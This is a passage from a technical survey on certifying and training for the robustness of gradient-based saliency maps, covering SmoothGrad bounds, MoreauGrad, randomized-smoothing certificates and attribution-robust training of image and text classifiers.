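*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) presents theoretical and numerical evidence that Gaussian noise also makes saliency maps depend less on the randomness of training. This matters to someone who uses a map to study a phenomenon in the data, but it does not limit what an attacker can do to the map of a particular image.

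### A guarantee for any number of layers

The guarantee for SmoothGrad follows from how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. Write p_x for the density of the noisy copies around x. The exact SmoothGrad map, with infinitely many copies, is the average of ∇f(z) over all points z, weighted by p_x(z). At a perturbed input x′ = x + δ, the gradients at the points z are the same and only the weights differ, so

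h(x) − h(x′) = ∫ ∇f(z) · (p_x(z) − p_x′(z)) dz

Suppose the gradient of the network is never longer than G. The kinks of a ReLU network, where it has no gradient, take up no volume and do not affect the integral. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ G · ∫ |p_x(z) − p_x′(z)| dz = 2G · (2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The last step holds because the two clouds differ only along the direction of δ. Halfway between x and x′ their densities are equal, and each cloud has a share of Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) on its own side of that point. Replacing the curve by its steepest slope gives a simpler, slightly looser Lipschitz bound:

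‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (G/σ) · ‖δ‖ ≈ 0.8 · (G/σ) · ‖δ‖

The bound does not depend on the number of layers, and it holds for ReLU networks. In the kink example, G is 3.6, so the bound for the two inputs is 0.054. The actual change was 0.021.

The overlap formula is the tightest bound provable from G and σ alone. The function G · |x₁|, which needs only two ReLUs, reaches it exactly for two inputs at equal distances on either side of zero.

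Depth still matters indirectly, because G usually has to be calculated from the weights. In the five-layer example with weight norms of 4, G is at most 1,024, the product of the norms. With σ = 0.15, the Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad is then about 5,400, compared with the Hessian bound of 349,184 for a softplus copy of the same network with β = 1.

The argument does not rely on h being the gradient of a smoothed function, so it also covers implementations that average the absolute values of the derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the resulting map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The same bound still holds because the vectors being averaged are no longer than G.

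Wang and colleagues prove a similar theorem from a different assumption. If the output f never exceeds F in absolute value anywhere, the exact SmoothGrad map has a Lipschitz constant of at most

2F/σ²

Their proof bounds the Hessian of the averaged network, which one can calculate from the outputs of f without its derivatives:

H = (1/σ⁴) · average of (εεᵀ − σ²I) · f(x + ε)

where I is the identity matrix. They bound the two terms in the bracket separately, and each contributes F/σ². The theorem is correct, though keeping the terms together would lower the constant from 2 to 0.97.

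Class probabilities meet their condition with F = 1, but most ReLU class scores do not, because they grow without limit far from the data. For a probability and σ = 0.15, the theorem gives a constant of 89 and the bound from the gradient gives 5.3 · G, so the theorem is tighter only for networks with G above about 17. In both results, more noise gives a stronger guarantee, and the guarantee does not depend directly on depth.

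Wang and colleagues also conclude that, with enough noise, the upper limit on how much the map can change is smaller for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient. As with the curvature theorem, a smaller upper limit does not prove that the map changes less.

### Which perturbations the guarantee covers

Two vectors no longer than G can never differ by more than 2G, so the Lipschitz bound is vacuous once it reaches that value. This happens at a perturbation length of about 2.5σ, whatever G is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a σ of 5% to 20% of the input range, partly on the recommendation of Smilkov and colleagues. With σ = 0.15, G = 1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the bounds for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels are as follows:

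| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Lipschitz bound | Overlap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| One value changes by 0.38 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Every value changes by 1/255 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 12 | 65 | 2.0 |

Changing every pixel of an ordinary 8-bit image by the smallest possible amount already goes far beyond the range in which the guarantee is informative. For a small CIFAR-10 image, the same change has a length of only 0.22, and the overlap formula limits the change in the map to 1.1 out of a possible 2. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is informative over an even smaller range, only for perturbations shorter than 0.8σ, or 0.12, because its assumption already limits any change in the map to 1.6 · F/σ.

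Noise with σ = 0.15 cannot hide a shift of 8/255 per pixel, even though the noise is plainly visible and the shift is not. In 150,528 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 58, nearly five times the length of the shift, but it spreads over all directions. Along the direction of the shift, its standard deviation is only 0.15. The shift moves the cloud of noisy images by 81 standard deviations in that direction, so the original and shifted clouds hardly overlap. Cutting the worst-case change to half of 2G for such a shift would require a σ of about 9, nine times the full range from black to white, which would make any image unrecognisable.

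All the perturbation budgets in Wang and colleagues' experiments exceed the range of the guarantee. Even the smallest, 2/255 per value, allows perturbations of length 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, while the Lipschitz bound becomes vacuous at lengths of 0.25 and 0.5 for their noise levels. The stability they measured on ImageNet must therefore come from properties of the network that G does not describe, or from attacks that were too weak.

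Like the Hessian bound, the guarantee applies to the raw map and can be much weaker for the normalised one. If the gradients at the noisy copies point in many different directions, they partly cancel and their average is short. If the average has length 0.1 and G = 1, the bound for the normalised map is vacuous for any perturbation longer than 0.02.

The derivation assumes the same σ at both inputs, but Wang and colleagues set σ to a fixed share of each image's pixel range, which an attacker can alter slightly. Fixing σ in advance preserves the guarantee. *AdaptGrad* raises a separate problem, that noisy copies can leave the valid range of pixel values and so add further noise to the map. For a black pixel, half of the noisy values are negative. Clipping them back to the valid range does not affect the bound, because the overlap argument holds for any vector that depends on the noisy copy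 and has length at most G.

### Ten copies instead of infinitely many

All of this concerns the exact average, but a computer evaluates only a finite number of copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) keeps the two apart as the expected and the empirical explanation. With n independent copies, the root-mean-square distance between them is at most G/√n:

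| Noisy copies | Limit on the typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 · G |
| 50 | 0.14 · G |
| 10,000 | 0.01 · G |

The error comes close to this limit when the gradients nearly cancel. If the true average has a length of 0.1 · G, a map from 50 copies typically contains more sampling noise than signal. Two maps of the same unchanged image can then differ by about 0.2 · G if each uses fresh noise. The guarantee for computed maps has to include the error e at both inputs:

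‖ĥ(x) − ĥ(x′)‖ ≤ 0.8 · (G/σ) · ‖δ‖ + e(x) + e(x′)

Reusing the same 50 noise vectors for every image makes the map reproducible. But for a ReLU network, the map is then an average of 50 piecewise constant gradients, so it is also piecewise constant. It can jump by up to 2G/50 whenever one copy crosses a kink, however small the step. An attacker who knows the noise vectors can also search for a perturbation that moves all 50 copies in a harmful way at once. With fresh noise, the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn.

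### Averaging the slopes instead of the gradients

Making the sampling error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies. To avoid this trade-off, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduce SmoothDiff in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. SmoothDiff splits the average gradient into averages for the parts of the network and concentrates on the nonlinearities. They report that this is more than a hundred times faster.

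The idea builds on the routes through the network, whose contributions add up to the gradient. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) separates each contribution into the weights of linear layers, which are constant, and the slopes of ReLU and max-pooling units, which depend on the input. In matrix form, for a network with three layers of weights,

∇f(x)ᵀ = W₃ · D₂(x) · W₂ · D₁(x) · W₁

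where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that contain the slopes of the hidden units. Noise at the input changes only D₁ and D₂. Averaging each of them separately gives

W₃ · (average of D₂) · W₂ · (average of D₁) · W₁

A network with one hidden layer and a linear output has only one slope matrix, so this equals the exact SmoothGrad map. With more hidden layers, the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the slopes along each route are uncorrelated or the errors on different routes cancel.

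Neurons in successive layers respond to the same noisy image, so their slopes will generally be correlated. The stack of ReLUs from the one-layer theorems is the extreme case, because at x = 0 all its units switch on and off together. The exact average slope is ½, but multiplying the layers' separate averages gives ¼ for two layers and 0.001 for ten, which is even less accurate than β-smoothing. If the slopes are independent, the product is exact at any depth.

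This factorisation therefore has no small error bound that holds for every network. A useful bound would have to include a measure of how strongly the slopes are correlated. In their abstract, Hill and colleagues claim speed and strong benchmark performance, but they do not claim a limit on the approximation error. Without such a limit, the Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad does not apply to a fast approximation of it, because the approximation error affects the guarantee in the same way as the sampling error e.

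### MoreauGrad

MoreauGrad, a method from 2023, smooths by minimising instead of averaging. It uses the Moreau envelope of the network,

f_ρ(x) = minimum over u of f(u) + ‖u − x‖²/(2ρ)

which is the lowest value of f that one can find near x, with a penalty for moving away. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes the envelope as a smooth approximation to the original function. For a convex f, as *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) sets out, it approaches f itself as ρ shrinks and flattens to the minimum of f as ρ grows.

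The explanation is the gradient of the envelope. If u* is the point where the minimum occurs, this gradient is

(x − u*)/ρ

Where f has a gradient at u*, MoreauGrad equals the plain gradient of the original network at u*, a nearby point that the minimisation selects.

The kink example is convex, so it suits the method. With ρ = 0.1, the scores at the two inputs are (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01). They differ by 0.028, which is exactly ‖δ‖/ρ, the theoretical maximum for a convex function.

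Reversing the sign of the output makes the kink point upwards like a ridge, and the minimum then lies on one side of the ridge or the other. The scores are (−3, −1) at the first input and (−1, −3) at the second, so the full jump of 2.83 remains. A real network usually has both positive and negative output weights, and therefore both kinds of kink.

The guarantee for MoreauGrad consequently needs an assumption that rules out such ridges. There must be a number λ for which f(x) + (λ/2) · ‖x‖² is convex, and ρ must be smaller than 1/λ. The explanation then has a Lipschitz constant of at most the larger of

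1/ρ and λ/(1 − ρλ)

The best choice is ρ = 1/(2λ), which gives 2λ. A ReLU network with even one ridge has no finite λ.

Averaging the network over Gaussian noise beforehand restores the condition. By the bound for SmoothGrad, the averaged network satisfies it with λ = 0.8 · G/σ. *MoreauPruner* (2024) follows the same order with the weights of language models, to decide which ones to remove. It proves that the minimum is unique if 0 < ρ < σ/β, where β is a constant for which adding (β/(2σ)) · ‖w‖² makes the averaged function convex. If the network's gradient is never longer than G, β = G is such a constant.

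Once the noise has done this, however, the Moreau envelope does not improve the guarantee. The averaged network's curvature is at most λ in both directions, so its MoreauGrad map has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ/(1 − ρλ). This bound is always larger than λ, the bound for SmoothGrad. With G = 1, σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.1, it rises from 5.3 to 11.4 and becomes vacuous for perturbations longer than 0.18 instead of 0.38. It also assumes that u* is exact. Computing the scores divides any error in u* by ρ, so an error of 0.01 in u* becomes an error of 0.1 in the scores.

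The construction can also produce sparse maps, which are easier to read. *MoreauPruner* adds a convex penalty on u − x to the minimisation. If that penalty is η times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u − x, each score is the matching entry of the gradient at u* moved towards zero by η, and entries smaller than η in absolute value become zero. The limit λ/(1 − ρλ) still holds. Applying the same threshold to a SmoothGrad map would also make it sparse and keep the tighter limit λ.

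## What can be certified by sampling many noisy copies of the input?

The guarantee for SmoothGrad depends on G, the upper bound on the length of the network's gradient, which is usually very large for a deep network. Randomized smoothing removes this dependence by counting votes. Each noisy copy of the image yields a yes or no vote on every pixel, and the share of yes votes lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network's weights are. The resulting certificates hold for ImageNet classifiers that are far too large for interval methods. However, they apply to an averaged and thresholded map and to very small perturbations. Researchers who tried to certify gradient explanations pixel by pixel could certify almost no pixels.

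### From a majority vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing began as a way to protect predictions. It turns any classifier into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. As with SmoothGrad, the distributions of noisy copies before and after a small change to the image largely overlap, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much.

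Suppose 90% of the copies of an image x are classified as "dog". The share at x + δ falls furthest if the "dog" region lies where the shifted cloud is thinnest compared with the original one. That region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the side facing away from δ. Measured along δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve, and a boundary with 90% of the curve behind it is 1.28 standard deviations from x. Moving the image brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. For an original share p, the new share is therefore at least

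Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and a step of length 0.1, the share can fall from 90% to 73% at worst. The overlap argument behind the Lipschitz bound for averaging would allow a fall to 64%, because it ignores how clear the majority was to begin with. "Dog" keeps its majority until its share reaches 50%, which cannot happen within the radius

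R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.15 · 1.28 = 0.19

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result for classifiers in 2019. It holds for any network and can be applied without knowing the weights.

The true share p has to be estimated from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies vote "dog", the true share is at least 77% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.11. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the radius is 0.17. Even if all 100 copies vote the same way, we can conclude only that the share is at least 93% at this confidence level, so 100 copies can never certify a radius above 1.5σ.

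### Certifying the overlap of the top features

An explanation has a score for every feature instead of a single label. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, show that the same bound works for any score between 0 and 1, since one can treat such a score as the probability of a yes vote. If the average score of a feature over the noisy copies is s, then at any input within a distance ρ it lies between

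Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ρ/σ)

Their method, sparsified SmoothGrad, obtains scores of this kind in three steps:

1. Compute the absolute value of the gradient at each noisy copy.
2. Replace the largest entries, for example the top 10%, by 1 and all others by 0.
3. Average the results over the copies.

A feature's final score is the share of copies in which it ranks near the top. Suppose an image has only six features, each noisy map marks three of them, and σ is again 0.15. The ranges are then as follows:

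| Feature | Average score | Range within ρ = 0.03 | Range within ρ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Within 0.03, C's lowest possible score is above D's highest possible score, so A, B and C remain the top three. Within 0.06, D might overtake C but not A or B, so the certified top-3 overlap is two out of three.

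A large image does not require comparing all pairs of features. Levine and colleagues prove that at least i of the top K features stay in the top K if the feature at rank i cannot fall below the one at rank 2K − i. If fewer than i stayed, at least K − i + 1 newcomers would enter, and one of them must have started below rank 2K − i. That newcomer cannot overtake any of the first i features, so all i would still be in the top K, contradicting the assumption that fewer than i stayed. The same proof works when rank i is compared with rank 2K − i + 1, so the published condition is slightly stricter than necessary. In the example with ρ = 0.03, it certifies only two of the three features. For an image with 150,528 values, the difference is negligible.

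A second theorem explains why sparsifying helps. Suppose a feature is among the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies, so its average score is at least 0.5. With σ = 0.15, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, its score stays above 0.29 after allowing for the perturbation and for sampling error. The mean score across all features is 0.1, so fewer than 35% of them can score above 0.29. The feature is therefore guaranteed, at the chosen confidence level, to stay in the top 35%.

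Sparsifying was essential in practice. When Levine and colleagues instead divided each gradient map by its largest entry and averaged the results, the certificates were vacuous. A variant that squares the gradients did no better, and its largest certified overlap was 0.00023. Part of the problem was having too few copies. With the usual 50 copies of an ImageNet image, the margin of error that covers all scores at once with 95% confidence is 0.395 in each direction, which leaves almost nothing to certify on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the margin is 0.031, but the certificates without sparsification were still poor, probably because a few extreme pixels determine the largest entry and push all other scores close to zero. Setting the top 1% of entries to 1 and the bottom 90% to 0, with the rest scaled in between, gave certificates almost as good as full sparsification.

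The ImageNet experiment used 64 images and a pre-trained ResNet-50. It certified the overlap among the top fifth of the features for perturbations of up to ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues report the overlap that at least 60% of the images reached, and this was clearly non-vacuous for sparsified SmoothGrad. But 0.03 is a tiny ℓ2 distance, which in an 8-bit image lets an attacker change only 58 of the 150,528 values by a single brightness step. In attacks with much larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of sparsified SmoothGrad was far more stable than ordinary SmoothGrad, but no more stable than the squared variant, whose certificates are practically zero. Certified and measured robustness can therefore rank methods quite differently.

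### A certificate for each pixel

A minimum overlap of, say, 60% guarantees that most of the important features stay important, but it doesn't specify which ones. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular spot on a scan will stay highlighted learns little from it. Anani and colleagues therefore certify every pixel separately. They treat the explanation as a segmentation of the image into important pixels (the top K%) and unimportant ones, and apply a smoothing method that Fischer and colleagues developed for segmentation networks in 2021.

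Each noisy copy produces its own map of important and unimportant pixels. If more than a share τ of the copies agree on a pixel, the pixel receives that class as certified, and otherwise the method abstains and colours it grey. The default settings are σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, which gives a radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · 0.67 = 0.10

All certified pixels share this radius. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the 100 copies must give the same class to show with 99.9% confidence that the true share exceeds 75%. The simplest correction for multiple tests raises this requirement to 96 if the same confidence must hold for all 50,176 pixels at once.

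The theorem guarantees that a certified pixel's class keeps its majority everywhere within the radius, but its share can shrink. A share of 76% at the original image can fall to just over 50% at the edge of the radius, where a new certified map might abstain on the pixel. So an attacker may be able to turn a coloured pixel grey, but cannot turn an important pixel into a certified unimportant one, except with the small probability that the sampling gives a wrong result. Keeping a share of 75% throughout the radius would require about 91% at the original image.

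The share of certified pixels, which Anani and colleagues use to measure robustness, also needs careful interpretation because it depends on K. Suppose an explanation marked a new random 5% of the pixels as important in each noisy copy (K = 5%). Each pixel would then be unimportant in about 95% of the copies, and with enough copies the method would certify nearly all pixels as unimportant, even though the map is meaningless. With K = 50%, it would certify none. Lowering K in the experiments also shifted the certified pixels from important to unimportant.

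Anani and colleagues compared twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. They drew 100 images at random from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence. Besides the certified share, they measured localization. For this test they arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid, explained one of the classes, and counted what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter. Random placement would give 25%. On ResNet-18, explanations computed for the input pixels gave these results:

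| Explanation | Certified share of pixels | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, IG | close to zero | good, but based on very few pixels |
| Guided backpropagation | close to zero | worst of the methods that pass scores backwards |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | second highest | near perfect for K = 10% |
| RISE | highest | near perfect for K = 10% |
| Occlusion | low | near perfect for K = 10% |
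| CAM, Grad-CAM and three related methods | low | worse than random |

RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages their effect on the output, while occlusion slides a single mask across the image. The CAM methods weight the network's internal feature maps. Neither these methods nor LRP are gradient explanations of the input in the sense used here. The certificate works for any explanation, but the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG have some of the lowest certified shares. On ViT-B/16, gradient-based methods again had low certified shares and RISE had a high one.

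A grey pixel shows only that the explanation maps for the noisy copies differ at that pixel, not that an attack exists. Some of the difference may arise because the networks normally classify clean images and handle noisy ones poorly. Still, an averaged map can look smooth even when the individual maps differ greatly over which pixels matter.

Certified shares rose when Anani and colleagues explained the last spatial layer of the network instead of the input and enlarged the result to the size of the image. The plain gradient was then among the most certifiable methods on the convolutional networks, but it localized no better than random. Its maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. CAM and Grad-CAM localized almost perfectly at this layer for K = 10%.

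The third test deletes the certified important pixels, starting with those that remain certified at the smallest K, and records how quickly the network's confidence in its original class falls. At the input, confidence initially dropped most steeply when the deleted pixels were chosen by LRP and RISE, and least when they were chosen by Grad-CAM. At the last layer, the prediction changed after one deletion step for most methods. Deleting the plain gradient's meaningless grid patterns also caused a steep drop, probably because deleting pixels in a grid damages the image everywhere. A drop in confidence is therefore weak evidence on its own that a map has found the relevant pixels.

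Raising τ from 0.60 to 0.75 generally improved localization, since only the most consistently ranked pixels remained. At τ = 0.95 no method certified anything, because 100 copies are too few. If the true share is exactly 95%, all 100 copies agree with a probability of 0.6%. This exceeds the 0.1% error allowed at 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote cannot establish that the share is above 95%.

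The radius can grow only with more noise or a stricter threshold. When Anani and colleagues added noise to reach radii of 0.17 and 0.22, most methods lost certified pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the default radius of 0.10 lets an attacker change about 650 values by one brightness step each. With τ = 0.75, certifying a radius of about 12, the length of the changes used in the 2017 attacks, would require noise eighteen times as large as the full range from black to white.

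### Can uniform noise certify the direction of a map?

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, try to certify the map without thresholding it. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, average the resulting maps, and aim for a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps h(x) and h(x + δ). Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance, so it is −1 for maps that are exact opposites. Let M be the greatest length of a single map, V the volume of one ball, and U the volume that lies in only one of the two balls around x and x + δ. The averaged map can then move by at most A = M · U/V, and the claimed bound is

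cosine similarity ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + A²)

for any network and any perturbation up to 2r. A simple function contradicts it. The gradient of c − |x₁| with respect to x₁ is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. Take two inputs that differ only in x₁, which is −t at one and t at the other. Their outputs are equal, and by symmetry their averaged gradients are exact opposites, so the cosine similarity is −1. With M = 1, the formula promises at least 0.45 for every t up to r.

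The published formula describes a shift perpendicular to the original map, but a shift of the same length that also points partly backwards can turn the map further. If A is smaller than ‖h(x)‖, the correct lower bound is √(1 − A²/‖h(x)‖²). If A is larger, the argument can't rule out a complete reversal, so it guarantees nothing. The published formula gives 0.71 when A equals ‖h(x)‖ and less when A is larger. Wang and Kong's reported values for MNIST and ImageNet all lie between 0.17 and 0.64, so A is larger than ‖h(x)‖ in every case and the corrected bound would guarantee nothing.

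High dimension makes this hard to repair. In an ImageNet image, uniform noise from a ball of radius 3.5, the largest tested, has a standard deviation of only 0.009 along any one direction. Moving the ball by 0.5, the smallest perturbation tested, leaves practically no overlap between its old and new positions, so an argument based on overlap alone cannot limit how far the map turns.

The experiments do support uniform smoothing as an empirical defence. On MNIST, Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images for each combination of settings, and no similarity fell below their claimed bound. For a conventionally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the top-k overlap of IG under attack from 47% to 53%. It slightly reduced the overlap for two of the three robustly trained networks, in one case from 71% to 67%.

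### The cost of sampling

Certifying an explanation multiplies the computation it needs by the number of noisy copies. Sparsified SmoothGrad with 8,192 copies needs 8,192 gradients for one image. IG takes 20 to 300 gradients per map, so the pixel certificate, which uses 100 copies, needs 2,000 to 30,000. RISE, the most certifiable method, uses 6,000 masks per map, so its certificate needs 600,000 forward passes per image. This much computation may be acceptable for a single medical scan but not for explaining every prediction of a busy service.

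Research on certified predictions is reducing the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calibrates a faster substitute to approximate the full certificate, with a controlled rate of false approvals. Both certify classifier labels. The first method looks difficult to apply to gradient explanations, because a locally linear network has a constant gradient and the approximation would remove the variation that the certificate has to measure.

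### Transformers and text

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it applies to image transformers as readily as to convolutional networks, as the results for ViT-B/16 show. Language models take words or word fragments (tokens) as input, and Gaussian noise cannot be added to these directly. It can be added to each token's embedding, the vector of numbers into which the network converts the token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does this to measure how much a token's score varies under random noise, but the result is an average and does not bound what an attacker could do. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor changes to tokens or embeddings can move the input outside the range on which the model was trained, which disturbs both the prediction and the explanation.

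A Gaussian certificate for embeddings would be mathematically valid but might not cover any real attack. Replacing a token in a text makes its embedding jump to another vector. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's vector, the certificate covers only the original text.

Removing words at random suits text better. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explains classifiers that vote over many copies of a text, each with most of the words masked. A word's score is proportional to the share of copies containing it that receive the predicted label. If a text has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them, changing one word affects 20% of the copies and changing two affects 37%. To change the overall label, an attacker must change the labels of enough of these copies, which tends to raise the scores of the altered words. From this, Wang and Jia derive a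 minimum number of altered words that must appear among the highest-scored ones.

Wang and Jia computed the certificate for three text datasets with BERT, an early transformer for language, using 10,000 copies per text and 99% confidence. The share of changed words that the explanation was guaranteed to detect grew with the number of words it reported and fell as the attacker changed more words. The guarantee applies when an attack has changed the prediction, and it ensures that the explanation reveals the cause. It does not cover attacks like those on saliency maps, which change the explanation while the prediction stays the same. The explanation's scores also do not use gradients. Wang and Jia leave provably secure explanations for general machine-learning models to future work.

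In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee about the prediction that works for any model and any explanation, and they test it on vision and language tasks. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, add up to r others at random, and estimate how often the label stays the same. About 150 random trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the selected parts of a photograph, but adding three more parts changes the label to coral reef. The explanation is fixed throughout, so a high rate does not rule out a completely different explanation for a slightly altered input. An attacker could also choose one of the rare additions that change the label.

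*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to methods that select the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Some of these methods score connections with integrated gradients. The guarantee covers edits to the dataset used for the selection, not changes to a single input. No known published certificate bounds how far a gradient explanation of a language model can change when someone edits the input text.

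## Can a network be trained to give stable explanations?

Smoothing and sampling average a network's maps without changing the network. Another approach is to train the network so that an ordinary gradient or IG map, computed once and without added noise, is harder to manipulate. In tests on image classifiers, this training makes the maps much harder to manipulate, often with some loss of accuracy. For deep networks, most of these methods are supported only by test results. Their theorems cover only one-layer networks, hold only approximately, or give bounds too loose to be useful.

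### Penalising attributions

As in their training theorem, Chen and colleagues compute IG for the loss ℓ instead of a class score, along the straight path from a training image x to a perturbed image x′. They propose two training objectives. IG-NORM minimises the average over the training images of

ℓ(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

and IG-SUM-NORM minimises the average of

max [ℓ(x′) + μ · ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

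In both, x′ may differ from x by at most ε in each feature, and λ and μ weight the attribution penalty. With μ = 0, IG-SUM-NORM is ordinary adversarial training. IG-NORM uses the loss on the unperturbed image, so it puts less emphasis on robust predictions.

No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so training alternates between two steps:

1. In the attack step, the weights stay fixed. An algorithm called projected gradient descent repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the quantity inside the maximum, and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed range.
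2. In the gradient step, the perturbed image stays fixed, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the objective.

Both steps take a lot of computation. IG is a sum of gradients at m points along the path, so differentiating it requires second derivatives at all m points. With only the first point, the largest possible penalty is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, and the attack step becomes unnecessary. Chen and colleagues show that this special case is the input-gradient penalty that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992.

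To test the trained networks, they attacked the IG maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. These are the results for Flower, a collection of photographs of 17 kinds of flower:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack on the prediction | Top-1,000 overlap | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.8% | 0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
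| IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all pixel pairs that keep their order after the attack minus the share that reverse it. Chen and colleagues preferred it to Spearman's correlation, which often stayed high on the Flower dataset even when the maps looked very different.

The 8.1% overlap after normal training is close to chance, since two unrelated maps of a 128 by 128 image, with one score per pixel, would share about 6% of their top 1,000 pixels. The attack therefore replaced almost all of the top pixels, but the Kendall correlation of 0.50 shows that it left much of the overall ordering intact.

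IG-SUM-NORM raised the overlap to 66.3%, but accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. All the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/136, which suggests a test set of 136 images, so the drop would be six images. IG-NORM achieved nearly the same overlap with only two more errors than normal training, but its predictions were much easier to attack.

On Flower, adversarial training alone produced about four fifths of the improvement in overlap, even though it contains no attribution penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, it produced only about a fifth. Top-100 overlap there was 39% with normal training, 46% with adversarial training and 72% with IG-SUM-NORM.

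Chen and colleagues write that their networks consistently have more robust attributions than adversarially trained ones. This is true for top-k overlap on all four of their datasets, but on Flower and Fashion-MNIST, their IG-NORM networks have a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarially trained ones.

### A jump that the penalty misses

The penalty does not directly measure how far a user's map moves. The function from the earlier kink example, 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows this if we treat it as the loss. When the input moves from (1.001, 0.999) to (0.999, 1.001), the function's IG map with a baseline of (0, 0) changes from (3.003, 0.999) to (0.999, 3.003), a total absolute change of 4.0.

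The training penalty instead uses the path from one input to the other. Each feature moves by 0.002, and the average gradient along this path is (2, 2), so the scores are (−0.004, 0.004). Their total size is 0.008, the largest that any perturbation of up to 0.002 per feature can give. The linear function 3x₁ + x₂, whose gradient never changes, has the same maximum penalty at the first input, so the penalty does not separate a function whose ranking reverses from one whose ranking is constant.

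It does discourage a loss that responds strongly to small changes in the input. Reducing this sensitivity also made the maps more stable in the experiments, but the example shows that it does not always do so.

The optimisation is also difficult. When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20, so Chen and colleagues conclude that training had not minimised this term effectively. They identify network depth as the main problem, because gradient descent became more unstable as networks got deeper. They suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, but also consider it possible that the architectures are unsuited to stable attributions.

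In ReLU networks, the attack step can also miss harmful perturbations, so the value it finds may be lower than the true maximum. Inside a linear piece, the only curvature the search can follow comes from the final softmax and the loss, and this curvature doesn't indicate whether a kink is nearby.

### Treating pixels and classes differently

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* adds two penalties to adversarial training. The first encourages the IG map for the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and the IG map for the strongest competing class to spread evenly over the image, on the reasoning that an object usually occupies a limited part of a photograph.

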